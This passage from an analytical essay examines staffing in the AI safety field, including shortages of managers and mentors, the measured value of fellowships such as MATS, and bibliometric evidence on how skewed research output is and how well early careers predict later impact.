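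Managers also free up senior researchers' time. Suppose a senior researcher could produce three times the field's average but spends a third of the week on supervision and administration. A manager who takes over half of that work frees a sixth of the week, which adds as much output as half an average researcher. A manager who does this for two such researchers adds as much as an average research hire. In a comment on the study by yams and colleagues, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that the team considered manager its most important open role and that a lack of management capacity was likely to limit its growth.

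### What employers told MATS

MATS collected the most detailed evidence for this view in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose their organizations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety organizations, think tanks and government bodies. Most interviews concerned technical work, with fewer on governance. Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, so readers cannot tell how many interviewees made a given complaint.

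According to the interviewees, many talented junior researchers want to enter the field, but even well-funded organizations have too few senior people to supervise them. Employers therefore look for people who can set their own research agenda and contribute right away. They also trust direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they know, more than credentials, interviews and publications, because a hiring mistake would use up scarce supervision time.

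The shortage of mentors can perpetuate itself, since juniors whom nobody hires do not become mentors. But a simple calculation suggests that mentoring is not the only limit on hiring. Suppose each senior researcher trains two juniors at a time, and a junior needs three years to become a mentor. If nobody left, the number of mentors would triple every three years, or grow by about 44 percent a year. Technical staff in the field have grown by about 21 percent a year, which requires fewer than one trainee per senior researcher. Either senior researchers take on far fewer than two juniors each, or something else also limits hiring. Teichman found, for example, that some larger organizations had people free to supervise new staff but could not hire because of internal headcount limits.

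Everyone involved in the interviews had something to gain from the answers. MATS raises money to train researchers, and employers benefit when someone else pays to develop their future staff. An employer may also find it easier to say the field lacks senior people than to admit it does not want to train junior ones. But MATS mainly trains people early in their research careers, so a finding that employers cannot absorb juniors does little to help its fundraising.

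### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS sorts the people employers want into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and advance an established line of research. Connectors link theory to experiment and start new lines of research; yams and colleagues put Evan Hubinger in this group. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to take part in it, but do their best work managing people and projects or communicating results. The types are loose, and experienced researchers often fit more than one.

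| Type | 2024 study (31 interviews) | Late 2025 study (23 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Iterators | First choice of AI companies and of organizations with fewer than ten staff | Still the strongest current demand, though employers expect AI to take over much of the work |
| Connectors | Little demand, except for people with a strong record of good ideas | Most technical organizations expect them to become more valuable within two years |
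| Amplifiers | First choice of organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing demand, especially in governance |

In 2024, many interviewees asked for about 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. They had long lists of experiments that nobody had time to run. By late 2025, according to Teichman, AI companies still wanted Iterators, but ones with exceptional research taste, because they expected AI to do more of the routine experimental work. Teichman did not check how well the 2024 answers had predicted later hiring, and the two studies may have reached different people, so some of the change could come from who answered.

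Several growing organizations told yams and colleagues that people with strong research vision seemed less willing to compromise. For management posts, they looked first for people skills and some familiarity with AI safety, and left the research vision to existing leaders. If these organizations are right, promoting the best researcher to run the team could take time from an organization's best research and give the team a poor manager.

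### The posts that employers struggle to fill

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of hiring needs, identifies research managers as especially hard to find among senior research staff, and notes that a good research manager need not be a great researcher. Senior operations staff are scarce too. Without a good head of operations, an organization may be unable to hire several more researchers, because nobody can run recruitment or build the systems a larger staff requires. Employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but tend to find committed juniors or experienced people with little interest in AI safety. The review estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, and reports that they leave promising projects unfunded because they have no time to assess them.

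The review does not independently confirm what MATS found. Weronika Żurek wrote it after four months in the field, relying on published posts, some conversations, and five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff. She warns that much of the material comes from a few organizations, particularly MATS.

Employers may also be causing part of the shortage. They usually hire from outside the field for finance and legal work, but tend to insist on people who already know the field for program management and field-building. Żurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the field. A reader replied that the environmental, labor and public health movements have tens of thousands of them. Many students who run university AI safety groups would make natural field-builders but aim for research, partly because technical jobs pay more. An employer that cannot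 find a head of operations should try offering a researcher's salary before concluding that no suitable candidate exists.

Job adverts give a different picture of demand. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 adverts for work in AI safety and security, each tagged with the main skills required. Research appeared in 43 percent of them, policy in 24 percent, software engineering in 21 percent, information security in 19 percent and management in 14 percent. Operations appeared in 19 percent, but the figure may be nearer 15 percent, because the tag also covered strategy until mid-2024. At AI companies, 49 percent of adverts were tagged with information security, the most common skill, and 37 percent with research. Of the 349 leadership posts, 52 percent were tagged with management and only 9 percent with research.

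Employers thus advertise for researchers about three times as often as for managers. The case for infrastructure could still hold, because a team needs more researchers than managers, and a post can be rare and still very hard to fill. The adverts do not show how long each search took or how many good people applied. They also omit jobs that employers fill privately, which probably include many senior ones. The figures for leadership posts do suggest that organizations need not draw all their leaders from their own researchers.

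The argument for training is unusually strong for auditors, because demand for them is rising fastest and one brilliant evaluator cannot audit every company. Irwin reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 under which outside auditors will measure AI companies against their own safety promises, and that members of Congress have proposed stricter audits. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. If each company used ten auditors with technical safety experience, the six would need 60, a tenth of the roughly 600 technical staff in the 2025 count of the field. Some of the work could go to cybersecurity or accounting specialists, but they would still need training in how AI models fail.

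Training may still come too late for the first deadlines. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that the bill she is drafting would have the government do some of the auditing until enough independent auditors exist.

### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal works on the team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) that funds programs to bring people into the field. It gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), she argues that many of the people Redwood, METR and similar organizations are now hiring would do more good by founding or joining organizations that recruit and train others. Someone who spends a little time persuading an equally able friend to make a career in AI safety has almost doubled their own lifetime contribution.

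The value of recruiting depends heavily on how quickly the recruit becomes useful. Suppose the next three years matter most, and a researcher spends the first of them recruiting and training one equally able colleague. If the colleague is fully productive after that year, the field loses one year of work and gains two. If the colleague needs two years, the field gains only one and breaks even. The value of recruiting also depends on most recruits eventually doing something other than recruiting.

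Bergal's main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, mostly from AI, or seemed likely to. Asked to name the four most important influences on their careers, 60 percent listed at least one program or organization that her team funded. University groups came up most often, at 25 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 percent. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a Coefficient Giving survey with almost the same result, so the two are probably not independent evidence. Bergal notes that some respondents came through the programs under study, that people may have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because Coefficient Giving was asking, and that the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. The survey also missed people who attended the same programs and then left the field.

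The individual stories are more persuasive about how field-building can work. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, was planning a career in finance. A call with 80,000 Hours during university persuaded him to explore AI safety before he was certain about it, and he spent a year on internships after graduating. He then joined Anthropic, where he found a mentor and a research area that suited him. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Bergal acknowledges that she chose the stories herself. But if some outstanding researchers enter the field through such routes, even an employer that wants only stars has reason to want the programs funded.

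### What fellowships change

MATS says it has supported 446 fellows over four years. It also says about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10 percent have co-founded organizations.

Such a percentage can include people working independently, without a job or internship. In an earlier survey in 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programs, or 46 percent of them. Of those who answered, 78 percent were doing alignment work, 49 percent in a job or internship and 29 percent independently. Independent work is often precarious and dependent on short grants. Because most alumni did not answer, the true share doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the others were in the field, to 90 percent, if all of them were.

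Neither figure shows what the alumni would have done without MATS. In the 2024 survey, 30 percent said they would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. She audited 17 programs and found that none had published a comparison between participants and similar people who did not take part. Only two reported a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

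She proposes counting a placement as adding to the field only if the person would not have entered it otherwise and the employer could not have found someone equally good. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows go on to jobs in the field. If half of them would have entered without the program, and employers could have filled half of the remaining posts just as well, the program has added 20 people. Nobody knows the real proportions, and the second is harder to measure because it requires asking employers.

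Training could be good value even after such a large discount. For early 2027, MATS offers technical fellows $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for compute over 12 weeks, or at most about $62,000 each. If every 100 fellows yield 20 additional researchers, that is about $310,000 per additional researcher, before housing, meals, travel and staff. This is roughly one year's pay near the bottom of METR's range, for someone who may stay in the field for a decade.

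Mentors' time is harder to buy. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, wrote in reply to Thomas-Walters that mentors volunteer, that they decide whom to accept, and that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows. If each fellow takes a tenth of a mentor's week, a cohort of 120 uses nearly three years of senior researchers' time. If those mentors produce three times as much as the average researcher, that time is worth about eight years of average research. A program that added 24 average researchers to the field would make up for it in about four months, but one that added only two or three would take years.

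Kidd also said that MATS mainly aims to speed people into the field, so a fellow who would have arrived two years later still counts as a gain. In the 2024 survey, 10 percent of alumni said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months. Other readers pointed out that a place on a selective program saves employers some screening. In a 2025 MATS survey, 32 people credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor, though MATS warns that engaged alumni were more likely to answer. Much of the benefit therefore came from making good people easier to recognize, which helps employers but adds fewer new researchers than the placement figures suggest.

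Thomas-Walters suggests comparing fellows who barely got in with applicants who barely missed out, since the two groups should be similar in ability. A reader who has rated applicants for ML4Good, another training program, objected that the top three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that the comparison would leave them out. Replying to a similar objection, Thomas-Walters said that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. If the top few benefit most from a program, adding places matters little, but if borderline fellows benefit most, the program should admit more of them.

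### More trainees than jobs

By the 2022 and 2025 counts, the field grew by about 230 people a year. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish fellowships in 2026, roughly ten for every additional job. Even if the 2022 and 2025 counts missed two-thirds of the field, there would still be about three fellows for every additional job. MATS alone could supply more than 230 people a year, since it now runs three fellowships a year with about 120 places each.

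The true ratio is lower because some people complete several fellowships, some return to university, and others replace staff who leave. Alumni also create jobs. About a tenth of MATS's 446 fellows, or 45 people, became founders, and organizations like Apollo then hire others. Audit laws could also open many posts at once. But Żurek found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that organizers are struggling to find applicants, or perhaps mentors, who meet their standards. Paying for more places would not fix either shortage.

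Field-building money could therefore go further if funders spent less on additional junior researchers and more on people who can supervise them. They could pay experienced managers to move into the field, fund time for senior researchers to mentor, or train people for operations and grantmaking. Kidd said on the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers are the easiest opportunity in field-building, and MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders. Progress in AI may strengthen the case. One reader of Bergal's post would already give early-stage training a lower priority because AI systems may soon do the research themselves. Another replied that most of what people contribute to AI safety does not come from their research.

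### Support without good research

A manager's value depends on the research being managed. If ten people are pursuing an idea that will never work, a good manager may help them find that out sooner but cannot make the idea correct. A 20 percent improvement also adds far more to a strong team's output than to a weak team's. For a researcher who produces six times the average, it adds more than an average colleague would. An organization that already has an outstanding researcher therefore has more reason than most to hire an engineer or a manager, and a strategy of concentrating on a few stars often depends on such people.

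The need for Amplifiers also depends on an organization's size. yams and colleagues found that organizations with fewer than ten staff often had little need for them, because the founders could manage a small team and were limited more by money. The need became strong at around 20 staff. A funder that required every small grantee to employ a research manager would pay for many of those managers too early.

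Interviews with employers are a poor way to find out whether the field has enough good ideas for all these managers to support. One reader of the 2024 study compared asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small organizations form around one person's research agenda and then hire people to carry it out, so they rarely ask for a second person with an agenda.

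## How skewed research output is

The value of a star, a wide intake or a good research manager depends on how unequal researchers' output is. People have been measuring this by counting papers for a century. Output is very unequal in every count, though less unequal than the most quoted figures suggest.

### Lotka's law and Price's law

In *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (1926), the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted each person's entries in two indexes. One listed nearly all the chemistry published between 1907 and 1916, and he took from it the 6,891 authors whose names began with A or B. The other was the index to a short history of physics up to 1900 that included only outstanding contributions, made by 1,325 people. In both, close to 60 percent of the people had a single entry, and the number with *n* entries was about 1/*n*² of the number with one. For every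 100 people with one entry, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

In Lotka's table, the top 6 percent of physicists made 34 percent of the contributions, and it took about 13 percent of them to make half. Chemists were more unequal, with the top 6 percent making 42 percent of the contributions and the top 9 percent making half. The top 1 percent made 12 percent of the contributions in physics and 16 percent in chemistry. Later writers often credit Lotka with showing that 6 percent of physicists wrote more than half of all papers, which his table doesn't support. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017), a study of university biology departments, repeats the claim in its opening.

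Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed a more extreme rule, that half of a field's papers come from a group the size of the square root of its number of authors. For Lotka's chemists, that would be 83 people, but the 83 most productive made 18 percent of the contributions. *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's “square root law”* stated the rule in exact mathematical form and found no evidence that real publication counts follow it. Paul Nicholls tested the rule on 50 data sets in 1988 and found that the square-root group wrote well under half of the papers.

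Price's law also gives inconsistent results when fields are combined. If 10 people in a field of 100 write half the papers, then in two such fields together, 20 people write half the papers, but the law predicts 14, the square root of 200. For the 1,100 people in AI safety, the law predicts that 33 produce half the output. If output is instead log-normal with a sigma of 1, the top 33 produce about 19 percent, and it takes about 175 people to produce half.

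### The challenge to the bell curve

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) found that researchers' output was closer to a power law than to a bell curve in all 54 fields they studied. They set out to overturn the long-held assumption among psychologists who study work that performance follows a bell curve. Their 198 samples covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Of these, 490,185 were researchers who had published in one of their field's five leading journals between January 2000 and June 2009. Among 25,006 agricultural researchers, a bell curve would imply about 35 people with ten or more papers, but there were 460.

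The top 1 percent of these researchers wrote 10 percent of the papers, and the top 5 percent wrote 26 percent. O'Boyle and Aguinis conclude that a small group produces the majority of output, but their figures imply that even the top sixth wrote slightly less than half of the papers. The middle two-thirds wrote 46 percent, and the bottom sixth wrote about 8 percent, since everyone in the sample had at least one paper.

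O'Boyle and Aguinis also compared only two curves, a bell curve and a power law. When two-thirds of the people have exactly one paper, a power law easily fits better than a bell curve, but that doesn't show that the power law is right. The table adds a log-normal distribution. The median researcher had one paper. The bell curve has a standard deviation of two papers, the value O'Boyle and Aguinis use, and I set the other two curves to match the researcher at the 97.7th percentile.

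| Researcher's percentile | Actual papers | Bell curve | Log-normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84th | 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 97.7th | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 99.9th | 26 | 7 | 23 | 38 |

A bell curve fits the output of the best researchers badly, as O'Boyle and Aguinis argued. But for the top one in a thousand, a log-normal distribution fits better than a power law.

In *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014), the psychologists Beck, Beatty and Sackett argued that the extreme results might come from the measures used, and that a valid measure of performance should reflect behavior and combine many behaviors. A count of papers in five journals measures a result, which depends partly on reviewers and co-authors. O'Boyle and Aguinis had deliberately left out supervisors' ratings because employers often tell supervisors to spread them along a bell curve. Results seem the better measure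 for hiring researchers, since no employer would pay a researcher ten times the usual salary for good work habits. The samples also leave out everyone who never published in a leading journal, and including those people would make output look more unequal.

### Power law or log-normal

Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, found that a power law fits Lotka's own data on chemists much better if its upper end falls off faster than a plain power law. With the plain version, one would expect about 43 chemists to have made 115 or more contributions in the decade, but Lotka's table has only one, Emil Abderhalden, with 346. Lotka thought such figures should perhaps be considered separately because they were not the work of one person alone.

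Delabays and Tyloo (2022), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of the Number of Papers within Scientific Journals*, counted each author's papers in 14 journals, including *Nature* and *Physical Review Letters*. A plain power law did not fit any of the 14, and for most it predicted more very prolific authors than there were. A log-normal also fitted badly. A power law with a cutoff was adequate for three journals and a related curve for two, but none of the distributions they tried fitted the other nine.

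Small samples make it hard to tell a power law from a log-normal. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and a log-normal bends gently downwards. With a sigma of 1.5, the log-normal's slope is about −2 at ten times the median output and −3 at a hundred times. Seeing that bend requires many people at the far end, but a field of 1,100 would have about 70 people above ten times the median and only one above a hundred times. With thousands of people, by contrast, Smolinsky warns that even a small departure from a curve can look decisive, so every simple curve tends to fail.

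An employer can mostly avoid this argument by using the top share. For a log-normal distribution,

top 1% share = Φ(σ − 2.326),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, or the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the middle. The top 1 percent of people begins 2.326 standard deviations above the middle. Weighting each person by their output moves the whole bell curve up by σ standard deviations, so the same cutoff is then only 2.326 − σ above the middle. For the top 10 percent, 1.282 replaces 2.326.

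| Sigma | Top 1% share | Top 10% share | 99th percentile compared with median | Group with a similar top 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 22% | 3 times | Ordinary jobs |
| 1 | 9.2% | 39% | 10 times | Authors in leading journals, 2000–2009 |
| 1.35 | 16% | 53% | 23 times | Lotka's chemists |
| 1.5 | 20.4% | 59% | 33 times | |
| 3.2 | 81% | 97% | 1,700 times | Y Combinator founders |

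The sigma of 1 in the earlier hiring calculations therefore matches counts of published papers reasonably well. Every log-normal distribution is technically heavy-tailed, but at a sigma of 0.3 the top 1 percent produce only about 2 percent of the total, a smaller share than in ordinary jobs.

The ordinary jobs in the table, such as cook and mail carrier, come from Daniel and Todd's review. Book sales, start-up profits and scientific citations are much more skewed. According to 80,000 Hours, the top 10 percent in these areas account for anywhere from a third to almost all of the total. Differences in ability show more in research than in cooking or delivering mail because research is complex and researchers organize their own work.

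Counts over a decade exaggerate the differences that an employer would see, because an employer pays by the year. A chemist who wrote one paper in 1908 and then left the field counts as much less productive than a colleague who wrote one every year until 1916. Suppose the time people spend in a field has a sigma of 0.7 and is unrelated to how fast they work. A sigma of 1 for the decade's output then means a sigma of about 0.7 for yearly output, and the top 1 percent's share falls from 9 percent to 5 percent. O'Boyle and Aguinis checked for this effect in their data on athletes' errors and penalties by comparing teammates within one season. A power law still fit better than a bell curve in 52 of 67 teams, so career length doesn't explain all of the skew, at least in sport.

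### Quality, volume and attention

Citation counts seem a better measure than paper counts because they give some weight to quality, but researchers can reach the same total in very different ways. Of three researchers with 1,000 citations each, one might have written a single paper that changed how others work, another 50 ordinary papers, and the third a decent paper with a famous colleague. An employer looking for important new ideas would want the first, but couldn't identify that researcher from the total alone.

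Bosquet and Combes (2012), in *Are academics who publish more also more cited?*, found that how much French academic economists published largely determined how much others cited them. Larger teams and wider networks of co-authors also raised citations substantially. Publication counts depend on how people share credit. According to *The Science of Science*, a textbook on the study of research, the typical scientist was an author of about 2.5 papers in 2015, and individual counts have grown because people co-author many more papers. In their graphs for two physics journals, Delabays and Tyloo found bumps where the huge teams of two CERN experiments had all signed the same papers.

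Highly cited papers are more concentrated among a small group of scientists than papers overall. John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues searched a database covering 15 million scientists and found that fewer than 1 percent published something every year, ZME Science reports. The Incidental Economist gives this group's share as 41.7 percent of all papers and 87.1 percent of those with more than 1,000 citations. Ioannidis chose the group for publishing without a break, so these are not top shares in the sense used here. Many of its members probably run laboratories and sign their students' papers. If a paper counts as theirs whenever one of them is an author, the 41.7 percent includes those students' papers.

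Attention also attracts more attention. Price described this process in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), using an urn of colored balls, and argued that it could produce Lotka's distribution. In the simplest version, the urn starts with one red ball and one white. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this many times. If each color stands for a researcher and each draw for a citation, then half the time one of two equally good researchers ends up with at least three-quarters of the citations. Delabays and Tyloo obtained curves like those of the journals they studied from a similar model, in which authors who have published in a journal are more likely to publish there again, until their careers end.

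Lotka warned that the shape of such a distribution "throws little or no light on the underlying physical relations". A skewed count could come from differences in ability that multiply, or from a process in which early success leads to more success. Agrawal and colleagues describe better evidence from cases where a researcher's status changed and the work stayed the same. One study found that winning a prestigious prize raised citations to papers the winner had already written, especially where the quality of the work was uncertain. Another used the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards and announced new proposals under the first author's name followed by "et al.", so a well-known author was sometimes visible and sometimes hidden. Proposals were more likely to be published and drew more online discussion when the well-known name was visible. A third study found that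 a retraction did little harm to citations of a star's earlier work, but less famous co-authors lost many citations to theirs.

Reputation affects citations, but these studies don't show how much of the total skew it explains. A researcher who gets a grant because of an earlier success can also use the money to do more real work. An employer should discount the part of a researcher's record that comes from reputation, but would still lose something by ignoring the rest.

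### Would someone else have found it?

Even a perfect measure of quality would credit a researcher with results that others would soon have found. Suppose a star researcher working alone would take a year on average to solve a problem, and that the star and everyone else work on it independently, with a constant chance of success each month. The star's contribution depends on how long the others would have taken.

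| Average time for the rest of the field | Average time with the star | Time gained | Chance that the star is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | 50% |
| 3 years | 9 months | 2 years 3 months | 75% |
| 10 years | 11 months | 9 years 1 month | 91% |

If the star is first, the publication record looks the same in all three cases, but the star has brought the result forward by 18 times as much time in the last case as in the first. Publication records therefore overstate the value to the field of researchers who keep winning close races, and understate the value of those who solve problems everyone else has neglected. This is a reason to ask candidates' colleagues who else was working on the same question, which a list of papers doesn't show.

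The objection is weaker if rivals would otherwise do something useful. When a star solves a problem quickly, the people who would have solved it later can work on other things. Without the star, the field would solve that problem later and have to drop its least important project. In a field with more good problems than people, that loss is real, but it may be much smaller than the value of the star's most famous result.

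### What carries over to alignment

O'Boyle and Aguinis found skewed output in all 54 fields they studied, from agriculture to women's studies, so output in alignment is probably skewed too. How skewed it is remains uncertain, because the field has no agreed measure of output. A paper represents different amounts of work in different fields, as *The Science of Science* points out, and alignment researchers also build evaluations, write forum posts, advise governments and design safeguards that a company may never describe in public. Someone whose work prevents an accident may have no evidence that it did. Citation counts may also mislead, because a method that helps companies build more capable models may be cited more than one that only makes models safer.

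A rough sigma can be estimated from people's impressions of who contributed most in a group of researchers they worked with. An ML4Good rater remarked that three participants out of 15 often had more impact than the rest. If a fifth of the people produce at least half the total, sigma is at least 0.84, which is close to the value for authors in leading journals. But this is one person's recollection of early-career trainees, and the rater may have said "often" because the most lopsided groups were the easiest to remember.

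An organization could get a better estimate from its own staff. It could list the projects it finished three years ago and ask several senior people, separately, to divide 100 points among the projects according to how much each had mattered, then divide each project's points among the people who worked on it. Unlike a rating scale, this doesn't push the answers towards a bell curve, and the delay gives people time to see which results others used. The estimate would still be rough. With 20 researchers and a true sigma of 1, the estimated sigma would often fall anywhere between about 0.8 and 1.2 by chance alone, which corresponds to a top 1 percent share of between 6 and 13 percent.

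Alignment employers also choose among people whom universities, fellowships and earlier employers have already filtered, and here the shape of the distribution does matter. If output follows a power law, the top 1 percent of an elite group produce the same share of the group's output as the top 1 percent of everybody produce of the total, but if it is log-normal, they produce a smaller share. For example, in a log-normal field with a sigma of 1, the top 1 percent produce 9.2 percent of the output. Within the most productive tenth of that field, the top 1 percent produce about 4.7 percent of the group's output, which makes the group only a little more unequal than people in ordinary jobs. 80,000 Hours reports that in practice distributions are often more heavy-tailed among higher performers, and that the top 1 percent of scientists differ more from one another than scientists in general do.

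Real filters select on forecasts, which are often wrong, so they remove less of the inequality. If universities and fellowships accept the tenth of people who look best, and their assessments have the 0.5 correlation assumed earlier, the top 1 percent of those accepted still produce about 7.5 percent of the group's total. An alignment organization's candidates may therefore look alike on paper but differ almost as much as researchers in general. An employer who relies on the same degrees, references and publications will miss most of the remaining differences, because the earlier filters did not detect them.

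## Whether early careers reveal who will do the best work

If a researcher's first few papers showed how good the later ones would be, an employer could hire outstanding people before their reputations made them expensive. The strongest evidence that early performance predicts later work comes from the citation records of physicists and the later careers of teenagers who competed in mathematics.

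### Ability and luck in a scientific career

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years, then found where each physicist's most-cited paper came in the order of their publications. It was equally likely to be the first, the last or any paper in between. They call this the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn won one for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire.

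Most physicists published their most-cited paper within 20 years of starting, because that is when they wrote the most papers. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, the timing of the most-cited papers looked the same. Papers written just before or after the most-cited one were cited no more than the person's other papers. So an employer who hires someone right after a breakthrough has no special reason to expect another one soon.

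If papers differed only by chance, the biggest hits would simply go to whoever wrote the most. This did not fit the data, because some physicists' papers drew consistently more citations than others'. Sinatra and colleagues therefore gave each researcher a personal factor, Q:

citations to a paper = Q × p.

Here p is the paper's potential, a random draw from the same distribution for every researcher. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Qs of 10, 3.3 and 1.5. A researcher with a Q of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers before their best reaches 30 citations on average. With a Q of 10, the best of 100 papers would reach about 250.

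Q also stays stable over a career. Sinatra and colleagues studied 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each and estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of each person's work. For 95 percent of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. An employer could therefore estimate Q by averaging the logarithms of the citation counts of a candidate's early papers, and expect it to apply to later ones. Because of the logarithms, a single hit has little effect on the result.

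According to Sinatra and colleagues, the error in Q falls below 10 percent after 20 papers. They also used Q to predict the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. For scientists who had written at least 100 papers, they used the first 20 to predict the h-index after 40. The true value fell within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71 percent of these scientists, and for 81 percent when they used 50 papers to predict the h-index after 70. These results are good, but about 95 percent would fall in that range if the model were exactly right. Q also identified Nobel laureates better than total citations or the h-index did, and the number of papers did worst.

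Even an employer who knew everyone's Q would find smaller differences than the most famous careers suggest. In this sample Q has a sigma of 0.46, so if all the physicists wrote the same number of papers, the tenth with the highest Qs could expect about 20 percent of the citations. Physicists also differ in how much they write, and those with high Qs write somewhat more. Including these differences raises sigma to about 0.85 and the top tenth's expected share to about a third.

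### Mathematical Olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which up to six high-school students from each country solve six problems for a maximum of 42 points. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, including those who later left mathematics. Among participants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics publications and 4.3 percent more citations. A one-standard-deviation difference, 11 points, therefore corresponds to about a third more publications and 60 percent more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the strongest predictors.

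Part of this difference arises because high scorers were more likely to become mathematicians. Only 22 percent of participants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and each extra point scored was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning one.

Gold medalists from the mathematical Olympiad were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, perhaps the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments. But only about nine of the 4,710 Olympiad participants won one, and the medal's age limit of 40 favors people who start early. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) counted 126 science prizes instead. One in 56 gold medalists had won one, compared with one in 862 graduates of Caltech, which had the highest rate among the leading universities examined. In the paper's 2025 version, the rate for gold medalists is 3 in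 100.

The other Olympiads predicted much less. In the 2024 data, participants in the biology contest had won none of the prizes, and those in the chemistry contest had won one. Olympiad problems have known solutions and short time limits, as Agarwal and Gaule point out, whereas a researcher must also decide what is worth studying. An alignment organization has good reason to notice a gold medal when hiring for mathematical theory, but less reason when it mainly needs research taste.

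Participants from low-income countries later produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations than people from rich countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule could not establish why. If the cause is fewer opportunities, a thin publication record understates the ability of some applicants from poorer countries.

### What the luck term contains

Forthmann (2023), in *Researcher capacity estimation based on the Q model*, fitted the same model to 20,296 scientists from many fields. He pointed out that the model's "luck" is everything about a paper's citations that Q does not explain, including differences between projects, how well each project suited the researcher, and noise. The model cannot separate these. If a researcher does brilliant work on one kind of problem and ordinary work on everything else, the model would count the difference as luck, but an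 employer who assigned that researcher to the right problems would get brilliant work much more often.

Q may also depend on factors outside the researcher. Sinatra and colleagues say they do not know how much it depends on a scientist's education or institution. A physicist who has spent a whole career in a famous department could have a high, stable Q partly because of the department, and that Q might fall after a move to a small non-profit.

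Forthmann estimates that the luck term accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in log citations between papers. He is optimistic about using the model to assess researchers, but only those with enough papers. Estimates of Q became reliable enough for research after six or seven papers, and for high-stakes decisions such as hiring after 15 to 17.

The variances that Sinatra and colleagues published imply similar numbers. The table shows how closely a record of a given length would track a researcher's Q and their expected total of later citations, which also depends on how many more papers they write.

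| Papers so far | Correlation with Q | Correlation with expected later citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The correlation of 0.5 in the earlier hiring examples is therefore about what three papers provide. The gain from further papers shrinks quickly. Even a perfect estimate of Q would correlate at only 0.77 with later citations, because Q reveals little about how much the person will write.

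All these figures come from people who stayed in research. Only about one in 80 of the physicists in the original data had a long and steady enough record to be included. An employer choosing among 25-year-olds must also guess who will leave research.

### Forecasts that fail at the top

Some forecasting models appear to do much better. In *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?*, Dong, Johnson and Chawla (2016) forecast the h-indices of computer scientists and explained 92 percent of the variation five years ahead and 75 percent ten years ahead. But an h-index can never fall, so researchers already have much of their future score when the forecast is made. The current h-index alone accounts for about 87 percent of the variation at five years and 61 percent at ten. An employer pays for what a candidate adds after joining, but these forecasts mostly reflect what the candidate had already done.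 Dong and colleagues also tried to predict whether a paper would raise its author's h-index, and found this harder for authors whose h-index was already high.

*Predicting publication productivity for researchers* (Xie, 2019) forecast how many papers computer scientists who were publishing in 2000 would write by 2018. The forecasts stayed close to the average for groups of researchers with the same number of past papers. Forecasts for individuals got worse as the years passed, and the model captured no regularity among the most productive researchers. A funder that supports 100 young researchers can therefore rely on the group average, but a non-profit that wants to hire one future star needs an individual forecast, which the model could not make reliably.

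### Top juniors and top adults

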